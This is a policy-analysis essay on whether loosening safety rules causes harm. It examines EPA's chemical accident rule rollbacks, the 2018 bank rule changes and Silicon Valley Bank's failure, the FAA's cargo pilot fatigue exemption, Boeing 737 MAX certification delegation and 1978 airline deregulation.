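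| 2024 | Restore and extend them | Cost of about $257 million | 488 accidents in 2016–2020, with damage of about $540 million a year |
| 2026 | Proposal to rescind most of them | Saving of $235–240 million | 147 accidents in 2014, 81 in 2023 |

In 2017 and 2024, EPA argued that the duties would prevent some of the damage from accidents, but did not estimate how much. In its 2026 proposal, EPA lists clearer rules and less duplication among the benefits of repeal, but puts no dollar value on accidents that repeal might allow. A month earlier, it had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air.

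An EPA spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the agency was working towards a final rule in late 2026 (*Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*). The rollback was still a proposal in late September, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* (2026), and no final rule appears to have been issued by early December. Until one is, the 2024 rule remains law, although plants have until May 10, 2027 to comply with its main new requirements.

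### The case for the rollback

Accidents fell by 45% between 2014 and 2023. The number of plants also fell, but accidents per plant still dropped by about 41%. EPA concludes that most plants already had successful safety programs, and that inspectors should concentrate on those that don't. EPA can still demand an outside audit or a safer process when it settles a case against a plant.

EPA also calculated that studying and adopting safer alternatives would cost the 662 plants $209 million a year. Accidents at those plants did an average of $278 million of damage a year from 2014 to 2023. By the agency's calculation, the duties would have to prevent about 75% of that damage to break even, and it knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half. It adds that a new process can bring new hazards, which engineers may not recognise when they choose it.

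The West explosion is also a poor argument for these duties. In 2016, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately, and an outside audit is unlikely to stop an arsonist. The Risk Management Program doesn't regulate ammonium nitrate, and neither the 2017 nor the 2024 rule added it.

But safer storage might have kept the fire from becoming an explosion, even though the fire was arson. The depot kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building, close to homes and a school. West is therefore a good reason to regulate ammonium nitrate, which EPA has not done under this program.

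### Fewer accidents and larger ones

The number of accidents is a poor measure of the damage, because a few accidents cause most of it. In July 2025, the Chemical Safety Board (2025), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published reports on 30 incidents that had caused about $1.8 billion of property damage, $1.28 billion of it in just two incidents. In EPA's figures for 2017 and 2024, yearly damage also roughly doubled while accidents became rarer, although part of that increase is due to inflation.

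The hydrogen fluoride release that people fear most has not happened. In the 1980s, the physicist Ronald Koopman and his team spilled 1,000 gallons of the chemical in tests for the oil company Amoco. They expected most of it to collect in a pool, but it formed a low cloud that could drift for miles. Ten minutes' exposure to a fairly small concentration can kill.

In June 2019, a corroded pipe burst at a Philadelphia refinery, and the fires and explosions that followed released more than 5,000 pounds of the chemical. The wind happened to carry it away from nearby houses. The accident did an estimated $750 million of property damage, Inside Climate News reports. A tally of the damage includes that sum but not the harm the gas could have done to people if the wind had blown toward the houses.

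A disaster that happens on average once in 50 years will probably be missing from a ten-year record, but if it would cost $5 billion, it adds $100 million a year to the expected damage. If EPA added that amount to its calculation for the 662 plants, the duties would need to prevent 55% of the damage instead of 75%. Supporters would still have to explain why anyone should expect the duties to prevent that much, or show that a disaster could be much worse or more likely than this.

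EPA's other evidence that the 662 plants are well run is weaker. About 72% of them had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. But the group had 184 accidents in those five years, and even if every plant had been equally dangerous, about 76% would have had none by chance. The percentage therefore doesn't help an inspector judge whether a plant without accidents was careful or just lucky.

The 662 plants also made up 6% of the total in 2023 but had 43% of the accidents. Some of that difference arises because a recent accident was one of the reasons for putting a plant in the group. Even so, the 2024 rule targeted plants where accidents were unusually common. Accidents at these plants fell by 30% from 2014 to 2023, less than the 45% fall across the program.

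### Port Neches

On November 27, 2019, two explosions 13 hours apart injured several workers at the TPC Group chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas. The head of EPA had signed the rollback of chemical safety rules a week earlier, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019).

The rollback can't have caused the explosions. It took effect only when the government published it on December 19, and plants would not have had to carry out most of the rescinded duties until 2021. The Chemical Safety Board later traced the accident to a polymer that had built up in a section of pipe with no flow. That section had been closed off for more than three months, so the danger was growing well before the rule was signed.

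Opponents of the 2026 proposal can make the same mistake. On May 22, a cooling valve failed at an aerospace plant in southern California, and a tank holding about 7,000 gallons of a chemical used in plexiglass was at risk of exploding. Scientific American's *Back-to-Back Chemical Accidents Raise Alarm over EPA Push to Reduce Oversight* describes the questions this raised about safety rules. The emergency may be a reason to want stricter rules, but the proposal did not cause the valve failure, because it had not taken effect.

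### Chemicals that harm slowly

When a face cream slightly raises the risk of cancer, nobody can tell which users developed cancer because of it, whereas the harm from an explosion can be counted.

On July 8, 2025, the European Commission proposed an omnibus that would amend EU rules on chemical labels, cosmetics and fertilisers. It expected companies to save at least €363 million a year. Much of the saving would come from simpler labels, including looser rules on print size. These changes may do little harm if people can still read the warnings.

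The changes to cosmetics rules concern health more directly. When the EU classifies an ingredient as causing cancer, damaging genes or harming reproduction, manufacturers have to stop using it unless they get an exemption. The Commission proposed giving them more time to withdraw products and making exemptions easier to obtain. It argued that the existing deadlines were unrealistic and that consumers would remain well protected. But it prepared a staff working paper instead of a full impact assessment, and estimated the savings without estimating how much illness the changes might cause.

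In November 2025, the EU adopted the most urgent part as a separate law, which postponed new labelling requirements to January 1, 2028. The changes to cosmetics rules were still under negotiation at the end of the year.

The Commission has also been planning since 2020 to revise REACH, the law that makes firms register and test chemicals. It originally aimed to restrict the most harmful substances in consumer products more quickly by dealing with whole groups at once. In July 2023, the Guardian reported on a leaked Commission assessment that put the health benefits of such restrictions at €11 billion to €31 billion a year and the cost to businesses at €0.9 billion to €2.7 billion.

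The Commission missed its own deadlines for proposing the revision. By 2025, it was presenting the revision mainly as a simplification. That autumn, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the draft impact assessment, and the year ended without a proposal.

Even if the leaked estimate was several times too high, the illness resulting from the delay may have cost more than businesses saved. As with the fire safety guidance before Grenfell, no study of repealed rules would include that loss. The Board's rejection also shows that demands for better evidence can hold up a stricter rule as well as a repeal.

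### What accident counts can show about the rollback

In the 2026 proposal, EPA objects that recent data do not show that the 2024 requirements reduce accidents. But the data end in 2023 and the main duties don't apply until 2027, so the data could not show such an effect. According to EPA, most of the 2017 duties never took effect either. The fall in accidents is good evidence that accidents can become rarer without these duties, but it doesn't show whether they would have fallen further with them.

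Not all counts show accidents falling. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a campaign group, analysed reports to the Chemical Safety Board and found that accidents rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. These figures don't contradict EPA's, which cover an earlier period and only the chemicals and plants in its program. Companies have had to report to the Board only since 2020, so some of the increase may come from better reporting. The Board's count also leaves out accidents that led only to an evacuation or an order to stay indoors. A coalition that tracks news reports has found about twice as many incidents, according to Coming Clean's *Serious Chemical Accidents Are Rising in the U.S* (2026).

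A comparison between states would be better evidence, and EPA has tried one. New Jersey has rules on safer technology. In 2019, EPA found that places with such rules had accident rates no lower than the national rate, and used this to justify the rollback. In 2022, it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion.

The later judgment was right. If New Jersey would have averaged one accident a year without its rules, and the rules halved that rate, the state would still have a 46% chance of three or more accidents in five years. Without the rules, it would have a 12% chance of two or fewer. A reviewer could therefore easily mistake a useful rule for a useless one, or the reverse.

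Part of the 2026 proposal would produce better evidence. Companies designing new processes would have to tell EPA which safer designs they had considered and why they had rejected any. If EPA chose to keep outside audits for ten years, plants would have to submit data on them, so officials could see what auditors found that employees had missed. If EPA abolished the audits, it could still learn from the few it orders in legal settlements, but it has said that those audits don't show which other plants need one.

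## Bank rules: the 2018 rollback and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Most of the chemical safety duties that EPA rescinded in 2019 had never taken effect, so nobody could see what they would have prevented. American bank rules offer a better test. Congress loosened them in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the change, failed less than five years later. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, then calculated how well the bank would have met the old rules.

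### Why bank safety looks like waste

A bank borrows from depositors, who can usually take their money back at once, and puts it into loans and bonds that pay out over years. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and bonds, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of shareholders' money, which is its capital. If borrowers default on $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe, but after a loss of $10 million the bank couldn't repay all its depositors in full. Capital rules set the minimum capital a bank must have.

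Liquidity rules address the risk that a bank has enough assets to cover its debts but can't turn them into cash in time. The most important of these rules, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold bonds to cover the withdrawals expected during 30 days of financial stress. In a stress test, the Fed or the bank itself calculates how a hypothetical recession would affect the bank's capital.

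These rules cost money in a calm year, because cash earns less than loans and stress tests take staff time. No American bank with more than $50 billion in assets failed between September 2008 and March 2023. A reviewer could have listed 14 years of costs without being able to name one failure the rules had prevented. Economists can estimate the benefit of capital by multiplying how much it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by the cost of a crisis, but they have few crises to learn from.

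### The 2018 law and the 2019 rule

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Fed to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply the standards to groups with more than $100 billion. Supporters in both parties argued that regional banks had not caused the crisis, were too small to endanger the financial system, and would lend more if they spent less on compliance. Barney Frank, a co-author of the original law, also thought $50 billion was too low, though by then he was on the board of a bank that would gain from a higher threshold.

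The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, thought that the yearly chance of a large bank failing was small and would rise slightly under the bill. It expected the bill to add about $670 million to federal deficits over ten years.

In October 2019, the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest standards to most of those with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. In the Fed's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2019), Chair Jerome Powell explains that this "tailoring" would match the standards more closely to each bank's risks. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Fed expected compliance costs to fall significantly. Fed staff also expected large banks' required capital to fall by about $11.5 billion, or 0.6%.

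The board passed the rule by four votes to one (RegReport, *Fed adopts three rules*, 2019). Lael Brainard cast the vote against it, objecting that it went further than the law required and weakened safeguards before they had been through a full economic cycle. Anyone who reviewed the rollback at the end of 2022 would still have found no bank failure linked to it.

### Three days in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. The bank put most of its new deposits into long-term bonds while interest rates were extremely low, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

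Then the Fed raised rates. When new ten-year bonds pay 4.5% a year, an investor will pay only about $76 for a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5%. A bank gets its $100 back if it holds the old bond until it matures, but loses about $24 if it has to sell at that price.

By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank classed as available for sale were worth $2.5 billion less than it had paid. It had lost about another $15 billion on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured, but didn't have to subtract that loss from its capital, which stood at $13.7 billion.

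On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Federal insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to take over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85% of all deposits. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, took 16 days to withdraw $19 billion.

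California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated that month that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, a figure it has since revised several times. The government protected uninsured depositors because it feared that their losses would spread panic to other banks. That is strong evidence against one argument for the 2018 law, that a bank of this size was too small to endanger the system.

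### The old rules applied to the same bank

For its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve took the data that the bank had reported and applied the earlier rules to them:

| Earlier requirement | How Silicon Valley Bank would have done |
|---|---|
| Liquid assets for 30 days of trouble | 91% of the minimum in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| Stable funding for a year | Passed |
| Capital, after subtracting losses on bonds available for sale | 10.4% of risk-weighted assets, instead of the 12.1% it reported |
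| Fed stress test | Every year from 2020, instead of a first test in 2024 |

Under the full liquidity requirement, Silicon Valley Bank would have been short of liquid assets at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. The shortfall would have been about $8 billion in December and $14 billion in February. The 2019 rule kept an easier version, set at 70% of the full requirement, but the bank did not have to meet it until late 2023. The bank would have met the easier version every month, so applying it earlier would not have given any warning.

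Under the old rules, the bank would also have had to publish its ratio every quarter. At the end of March 2022 the gap was less than 1%, and the bank's bond losses were smaller than they later became. If managers had started closing the gap then, they might have avoided the rushed sale that set off the run. In July 2018 the Fed also raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The team that took over in 2021 had 20 people, compared with about eight on the previous team.

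But the old rules could hardly have stopped the run once it began. A shortfall of 17%, or $14 billion, implies that the bank would have been required to hold enough liquid assets to cover about $80 billion in outflows over 30 days. Customers tried to withdraw about $140 billion in two days, so the bank would have run out of cash even if it had met the requirement exactly.

The old rules also would not have dealt with the bank's main weakness, which was that its long-term bonds lost value when interest rates rose. The liquidity rule would have allowed it to hold long-term government bonds, which also lose value when rates rise. The capital rule would have counted losses on bonds available for sale but not the $15 billion of losses on the bank's other bonds, and the resulting capital ratio of 10.4% was well above the usual 7% minimum. The Fed's main stress-test scenarios in those years combined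 a severe recession with falling interest rates, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable.

The bank would also have had to run its own stress tests, which might have included a scenario of rising interest rates. But its managers tended to change the assumptions when they disliked the results. In April 2022, when a model showed too much interest-rate risk, they changed its assumptions about deposits rather than the bank's bond holdings.

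A failed test also might not have led to action. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed the liquidity test it did have to run. This broke a Fed regulation, but supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter. The Fed also says that, under the old rules, the bank might have avoided the full requirements by keeping its foreign business below $10 billion.

The Fed concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in RegReport, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). That seems right, because the old rules would have given an earlier warning and a somewhat larger cash reserve, but someone would still have had to act on the warning.

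The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's rate rises than on the 2018 law. Higher rates caused the losses on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. But rates rose for every bank and most survived, so higher rates don't explain why Silicon Valley Bank was so exposed or why nobody made it change course.

### Supervisors who waited for more evidence

When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. It had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors issued no formal finding about that risk until November 2022. Starting in 2022, they also spent over seven months drafting an agreement to make the bank fix its wider problems, but the bank failed before they could deliver it.

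Fed staff told the reviewers in 2023 that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to have stronger proof before criticising one, though no written policy required this. In 2021, supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

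The Grenfell inquiry found something similar in Britain's housing department, where a policy of cutting rules discouraged officials from acting on dangers they knew about. The evidence about the bank's supervisors is weaker, because staff who had missed a disaster had a reason to blame their superiors. The review also says it is difficult to judge how much the change in policy affected supervision of the bank.

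Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, rejects that explanation. In September 2026 she presented the first findings of a new review by the consulting firm Starling. The review concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, according to the journalist Liezel Once (2026) in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. Examiners believed they were personally safer doing nothing than acting and being wrong. Fear of blame seems to have made them too lenient, although critics of precaution usually expect it to make regulators too strict.

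Bowman also said that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays in supervision. Even if that is true, it does not change the Fed's estimate of the liquidity shortfall. In the Fed's table, the bank first fails the old liquidity requirement in March 2022, which is also when supervisors should have known about the problems.

Neither review came from a neutral party. Bowman voted for the 2019 rule, and a month after the bank failed, she said the failure was not an indictment of the regulatory system (Lang, 2023, *Fed's Bowman says bank failures not indictment of broader regulatory regime*). Senators wrote in a letter that Starling seemed closely connected to Randal Quarles, who had designed the rule (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Fed has not released the full report, and the first findings mainly reassess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing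 record, leaves new insights for later*).

Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, wanted stricter rules. Bowman complained that other board members did not get to review Barr's report before he published it, according to AFP's *Senior Fed official calls for 'impartial' review into bank failures* (2023). The law firm Davis Polk calls the report essentially a self-assessment, written under extreme time pressure. Self-assessments are usually lenient, though, and this one was harsh about the Fed's own staff. The most reliable finding is that supervisors saw serious problems and waited to act, because both reviews found this.

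### Two years from tightening to loosening

At first the Fed planned to tighten its rules. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reported in April 2023 that the Fed had signalled an overhaul of the rules for medium-size banks. Later that year, regulators proposed new capital rules based on Basel III, the international standards agreed after the 2008 crisis. They expected the proposal to raise capital requirements by 16% for the banks affected. In 2024 they scaled it back to a 9% rise for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

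By April 2025, two years after the bank failed, the Fed was proposing to relax its stress tests. In March 2026, regulators withdrew the 2023 capital proposal (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The replacement would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5%, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). The Fed's board was due to vote on the final version on December 10, 2026 (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

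The Fed finalized the stress-test changes on September 30 by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will average each bank's results over two years and ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year. It argues that these changes make requirements steadier and let outsiders find mistakes in its models. When it proposed the model and scenario changes, the Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that they would not materially change banks' total capital requirements.

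Averaging two years of results slows the response to a bank whose risks are growing quickly. If a test finds that a recession would cost a bank 2% of its risk-weighted assets one year and 6% the next, the average is 4%. Barr raised a related objection in February 2026, when the board kept banks' stress-test requirements at their old levels for the year. In his dissent, he called those levels outdated and said that inviting comments on the models would make the tests stagnate (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

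Regulators have also loosened the leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital against all of a bank's assets, however safe they are. They argued that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding government bonds. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fed announced plans to raise the bank size at which tougher standards begin. Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%.

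Bowman wants to adjust the dollar thresholds every five years, because economic growth and inflation can push a bank into a stricter category even when its risks haven't changed. This is a sensible reason to update old thresholds, but inflation can't account for Congress's 2018 increase from $50 billion to $250 billion. Adjusting for inflation from 2010 to 2018 would have raised the threshold to only about $58 billion.

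### The evidence regulators cite now

Bowman's case for lower capital requirements relies partly on mortgages. FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight* cites her testimony that banks made about 60% of American mortgages in 2008 but only about 35% in 2023. Capital rules, lawsuits over old mortgages and competition from online lenders may all have contributed to the fall. The figures also don't show whether borrowers ended up with fewer loans, because other companies took over much of the business.

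Barr points out that stress tests have helped raise large banks' capital ratios from 5% to at least 12% since the financial crisis (reported in GARP, 2026). This increase shows that the rules changed what banks did, but not how many failures they prevented. As in other simplification reviews, the paperwork is easier to count. The Federal Reserve (2025) expected one change to its stress-test forms to save each bank an average of more than 10,000 pages.

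In her speech *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman also notes that Silicon Valley Bank failed despite dozens of open supervisory findings, and she concludes that more findings do not mean better supervision. She is right that the number of findings is a poor measure. But several of them concerned liquidity and risk management, problems that contributed to the bank's failure, so supervisors needed to enforce the findings they had.

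Europe and Britain have moved in the same direction, partly because of the United States. Both postponed parts of their Basel rules to January 2027 while they waited to see what American regulators would do. In December 2025, the European Central Bank recommended merging banks' many layers of required extra capital into two, and said this should not make banks less resilient.

That month, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the capital British banks need from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. It gave verifiable reasons, including a fall in the average riskiness of banks' assets, and weighed the damage from financial crises against the cost of more expensive loans.

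## Aviation rules: exemptions, delegation and a counter-example

In the chemical and banking cases, regulators loosened duties they had already adopted. In 2011 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead left cargo airlines out of a new safety rule. The rule limits the working hours of passenger airline pilots to reduce mistakes caused by tiredness.

### Cargo pilots and the fatigue rule

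Under the old rules, pilots could in effect work 16 hours a day, whatever time they started. In February 2009 a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, did not name fatigue as a cause, but it urged the FAA to address it. In 2010 Congress ordered new limits. The new rule shortens the working day for pilots who fly at night or make many landings. It also gives pilots ten hours of rest between shifts, including a chance to sleep for eight.

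The FAA's first draft of its duty and rest rules covered cargo airlines too, because tiredness affects all pilots in the same way. The Cargo Airline Association (2011) told the White House that the rules would make flying less safe and seriously harm cargo airlines. *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), the FAA's final version, let cargo airlines choose whether to comply. The agency estimated that avoiding one fatal cargo crash would be worth $20 million to $33 million, while applying the rule to cargo would cost $306 million, so the rule would have had to prevent at least ten such crashes to break even.

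The Independent Pilots Association, the union of UPS pilots, sued. While preparing its defence, the FAA found mistakes in its cost figures and had them recalculated. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) gives all three sets of estimates for 2012 to 2023, in millions of dollars:

| Estimate | Passenger cost | Passenger benefit | Cargo cost | Cargo benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
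| Original | 390 | 376–716 | 306 | 20–33 |
| First revision | 457 | 401–757 | 550 | 5–31 |
| Final, 2014 | 462 | 401–757 | 452 | 3–10 |

Even for passenger airlines, the cost exceeded the lower benefit estimate every time. The FAA justified the rule by citing the higher estimate and unquantified benefits, and noted that saving 85 lives in ten years would be enough to justify the cost. At the same cost per life, the cargo rule would have needed to save about 83 lives or prevent equivalent damage, but most cargo planes carry only a few people.

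The FAA estimated the rule's benefit by looking at past accidents and judging how likely the rule would have been to prevent each one. Its analysis included only one cargo accident, and it initially rated the rule 75% effective against it. The FAA cut that rating to 15% after the cargo airlines' association pointed out that the crew's schedule would have complied with the new rule.

The benefit is very uncertain because the record contains only one accident, and the true average for a period of that length could plausibly be as high as 5.6 accidents. But multiplying the FAA's highest final estimate by 5.6 gives a benefit of only $56 million. Restoring the 75% rating as well would raise it to about $280 million, still far below the cost. So the cost probably exceeds the benefit despite the small sample.

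A crash in a crowded neighbourhood could change the result. In 1992 an El Al cargo plane hit an apartment building in Amsterdam and killed 43 people, most of them on the ground, although tiredness did not cause that crash. The FAA's higher estimate allowed for deaths on the ground, but there had been too few accidents to tell how often to expect such crashes.

Several pilots' organisations called the exemption a mistake, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012). The unions also argued that the FAA had no right to consider costs. Congress had told the agency to use the "best available scientific information" and listed twelve factors, none of them cost. But the law also let the agency consider any other matters it thought appropriate. In *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the D.C. Circuit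 found it reasonable for the FAA to weigh costs and rejected the union's challenge.

### UPS Flight 1354

Before dawn on August 14, 2013, while the lawsuit was pending, a UPS cargo plane crashed just short of the runway in Birmingham, Alabama. The crash killed both pilots, who had complained about fatigue and work schedules. Their union cited it as a reason to extend the rule to cargo flights.

The NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014) found that the first officer was tired because she had slept too little and was working at night. Her fatigue and the rushed approach probably led to several of her mistakes. The captain may also have been tired because of the hour. But the NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the pilots' decision to continue a landing they should have abandoned and their failure to watch their altitude. *'Sooo tired'* (Werfelman,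 2014) lists fatigue as one of four contributing factors.

By September 2014, the NTSB had also found, as UPS had, that the crew's schedule would have complied with the passenger rule. In February, Claims Journal (2014) had reported the agency's objection that UPS's analysis left out earlier multiday trips.

The board still wanted the rule to cover cargo pilots. But board member Robert Sumwalt thought the Birmingham crash was poor evidence for extending the rule, and said the board would not "sacrifice our credibility" by using the crash that way (Lowy, 2014, *Safety board finds multiple errors in UPS crash*).

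A limit on working hours gives pilots time to sleep but can't ensure that they use it. UPS already allowed tired pilots to withdraw from a flight, but the first officer did not. In a union survey, 88% of UPS pilots said they feared scrutiny if they reported being too tired to fly. If they were right, making it safe to report fatigue might have done more for this crew than shorter hours. UPS rejected the finding that night flying had tired the pilots, since the captain had not flown for ten days and the first officer had been off for eight of the previous ten.

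### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. For many years it appointed these employees individually. From 2009, Boeing ran its own authorised unit and chose its members, while the FAA supervised the unit.

Suppose a rule requires a wing to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. One Boeing engineer tests the wing, and another, acting for the FAA, checks the results and signs the approval. The second engineer may understand the wing better than any FAA official, and the arrangement saves time. But Boeing pays both engineers, and it loses money if the approval is late.

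The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

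The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but many of the officials involved didn't know. A House committee reported in 2020 that, among Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA and answered a 2016 company survey, 39% said they saw potential for undue pressure.

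Delegation was only part of the problem. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. That could also have happened if the FAA had delegated less of the work. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the FAA had excused the MAX from part of a newer standard for cockpit warnings, after Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

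The FAA also had a warning that didn't depend on Boeing's paperwork. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Officials had an estimate of the harm but relied too heavily on a temporary remedy.

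Congress expanded delegation in a law that President Donald Trump signed on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The law required the FAA to fully delegate the tasks listed in a manufacturer's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety. At the time, accidents on scheduled US passenger airlines had killed only one passenger since the Buffalo crash of 2009.

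The 2018 law can't have caused the design failure, because the FAA had certified the MAX 19 months earlier. Blaming the law repeats the mistake of blaming the chemical safety rollback for the Port Neches explosions. The crashes are still evidence against expanding delegation, since they revealed how little the FAA knew about work it had already handed over.

Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020. Manufacturers still check much of their own work, but the FAA has to approve the individual employees who act for it. The FAA also can't delegate checks on critical new features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS and allows fines for managers who pressure employees acting for the FAA.

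### The airline deregulation of 1978

Until 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes US airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then removed those controls in stages. Critics predicted that airlines would skimp on maintenance and training to compete on price, that inexperienced companies would enter the business, and that more passengers would die.

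The accident rate kept falling after deregulation in 1978. *Fear of Flying?* (1992), a review of the research by the economist Nancy Rose, found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. The falling rate doesn't prove that deregulation made flying safer, because the rate was already falling before 1978 and might have fallen faster without deregulation. But US airlines made millions of flights a year, so a large increase in accidents would have been hard to miss.

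The critics' reasoning was plausible. In an earlier study of large airlines, Rose had found that lower profits tended to be followed by more accidents, especially at the smaller ones. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989) found that new jet airlines had worse safety records than established ones, though Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) found no clear difference. Competition may therefore have added some risk, but not enough to outweigh the factors making flying safer.

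The main reason the prediction failed is probably that Congress removed price rules but kept safety rules. If a government stops setting fares, an airline may be more tempted to put off an engine inspection, but it still has to do the inspection. The FAA also hired more inspectors in the 1980s. The 1978 law is therefore good evidence that a country can free prices without more crashes, but little evidence of what would happen if inspections became optional.

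Deregulation probably also saved the lives of people nobody could identify. Lower fares led some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is more dangerous. Lawrence Bylow and Ian Savage (1991) estimated that this prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year.

In 1996, ValuJet, a young low-cost airline, lost a plane and 110 people in Florida after oxygen generators that a contractor had wrongly packed caught fire in the hold. Critics of deregulation could cite the crash, but the NTSB also blamed the FAA for not requiring fire detection and suppression in that type of hold. The FAA had considered such a rule and rejected it because it decided that the cost outweighed the benefit, but it adopted one in 1998. The earlier rejection is more like the cargo exemption than the end of price controls.

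The failed prediction is a good reason to distrust general warnings that any loosening of rules will lead to crashes. A warning about a particular fault deserves more weight because others can test it before anyone dies. For example, an engineer might warn that one bad sensor could push a plane's nose down.

### What the FAA has cut since 2025

The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated in mid-September, lists twelve proposals since May and one final rule. The final rule adds a safety duty by requiring cockpit voice recorders on newly built planes to keep 25 hours of sound instead of two, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair companies. If a crew makes a dangerous mistake but lands safely, a two-hour recorder may erase the evidence on the next flight.

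Some of the proposals are housekeeping. The FAA (2026) issued one to help carry out the ten-for-one order, and it would remove obsolete references to pilot certificates from the last century. Agencies can therefore find at least some repeals that don't remove any protection.

The largest technical proposal would change the standards for certifying airliners. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) explains that some new designs don't fit the wording of the rules, so manufacturers must apply for exemptions or special conditions. The FAA has granted some of these so often that it wants to write them into the rules. The Department of Transportation calls the proposal "deregulatory and relieving" and expects lower costs with no loss of safety. The safety records of aircraft that already fly under the exemptions would be a good test of that expectation.

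The same proposal would also add protections. For example, propeller planes would need a device that stops pilots from moving the power levers in flight to settings meant for the ground, unless the plane is certified to use those settings in flight.

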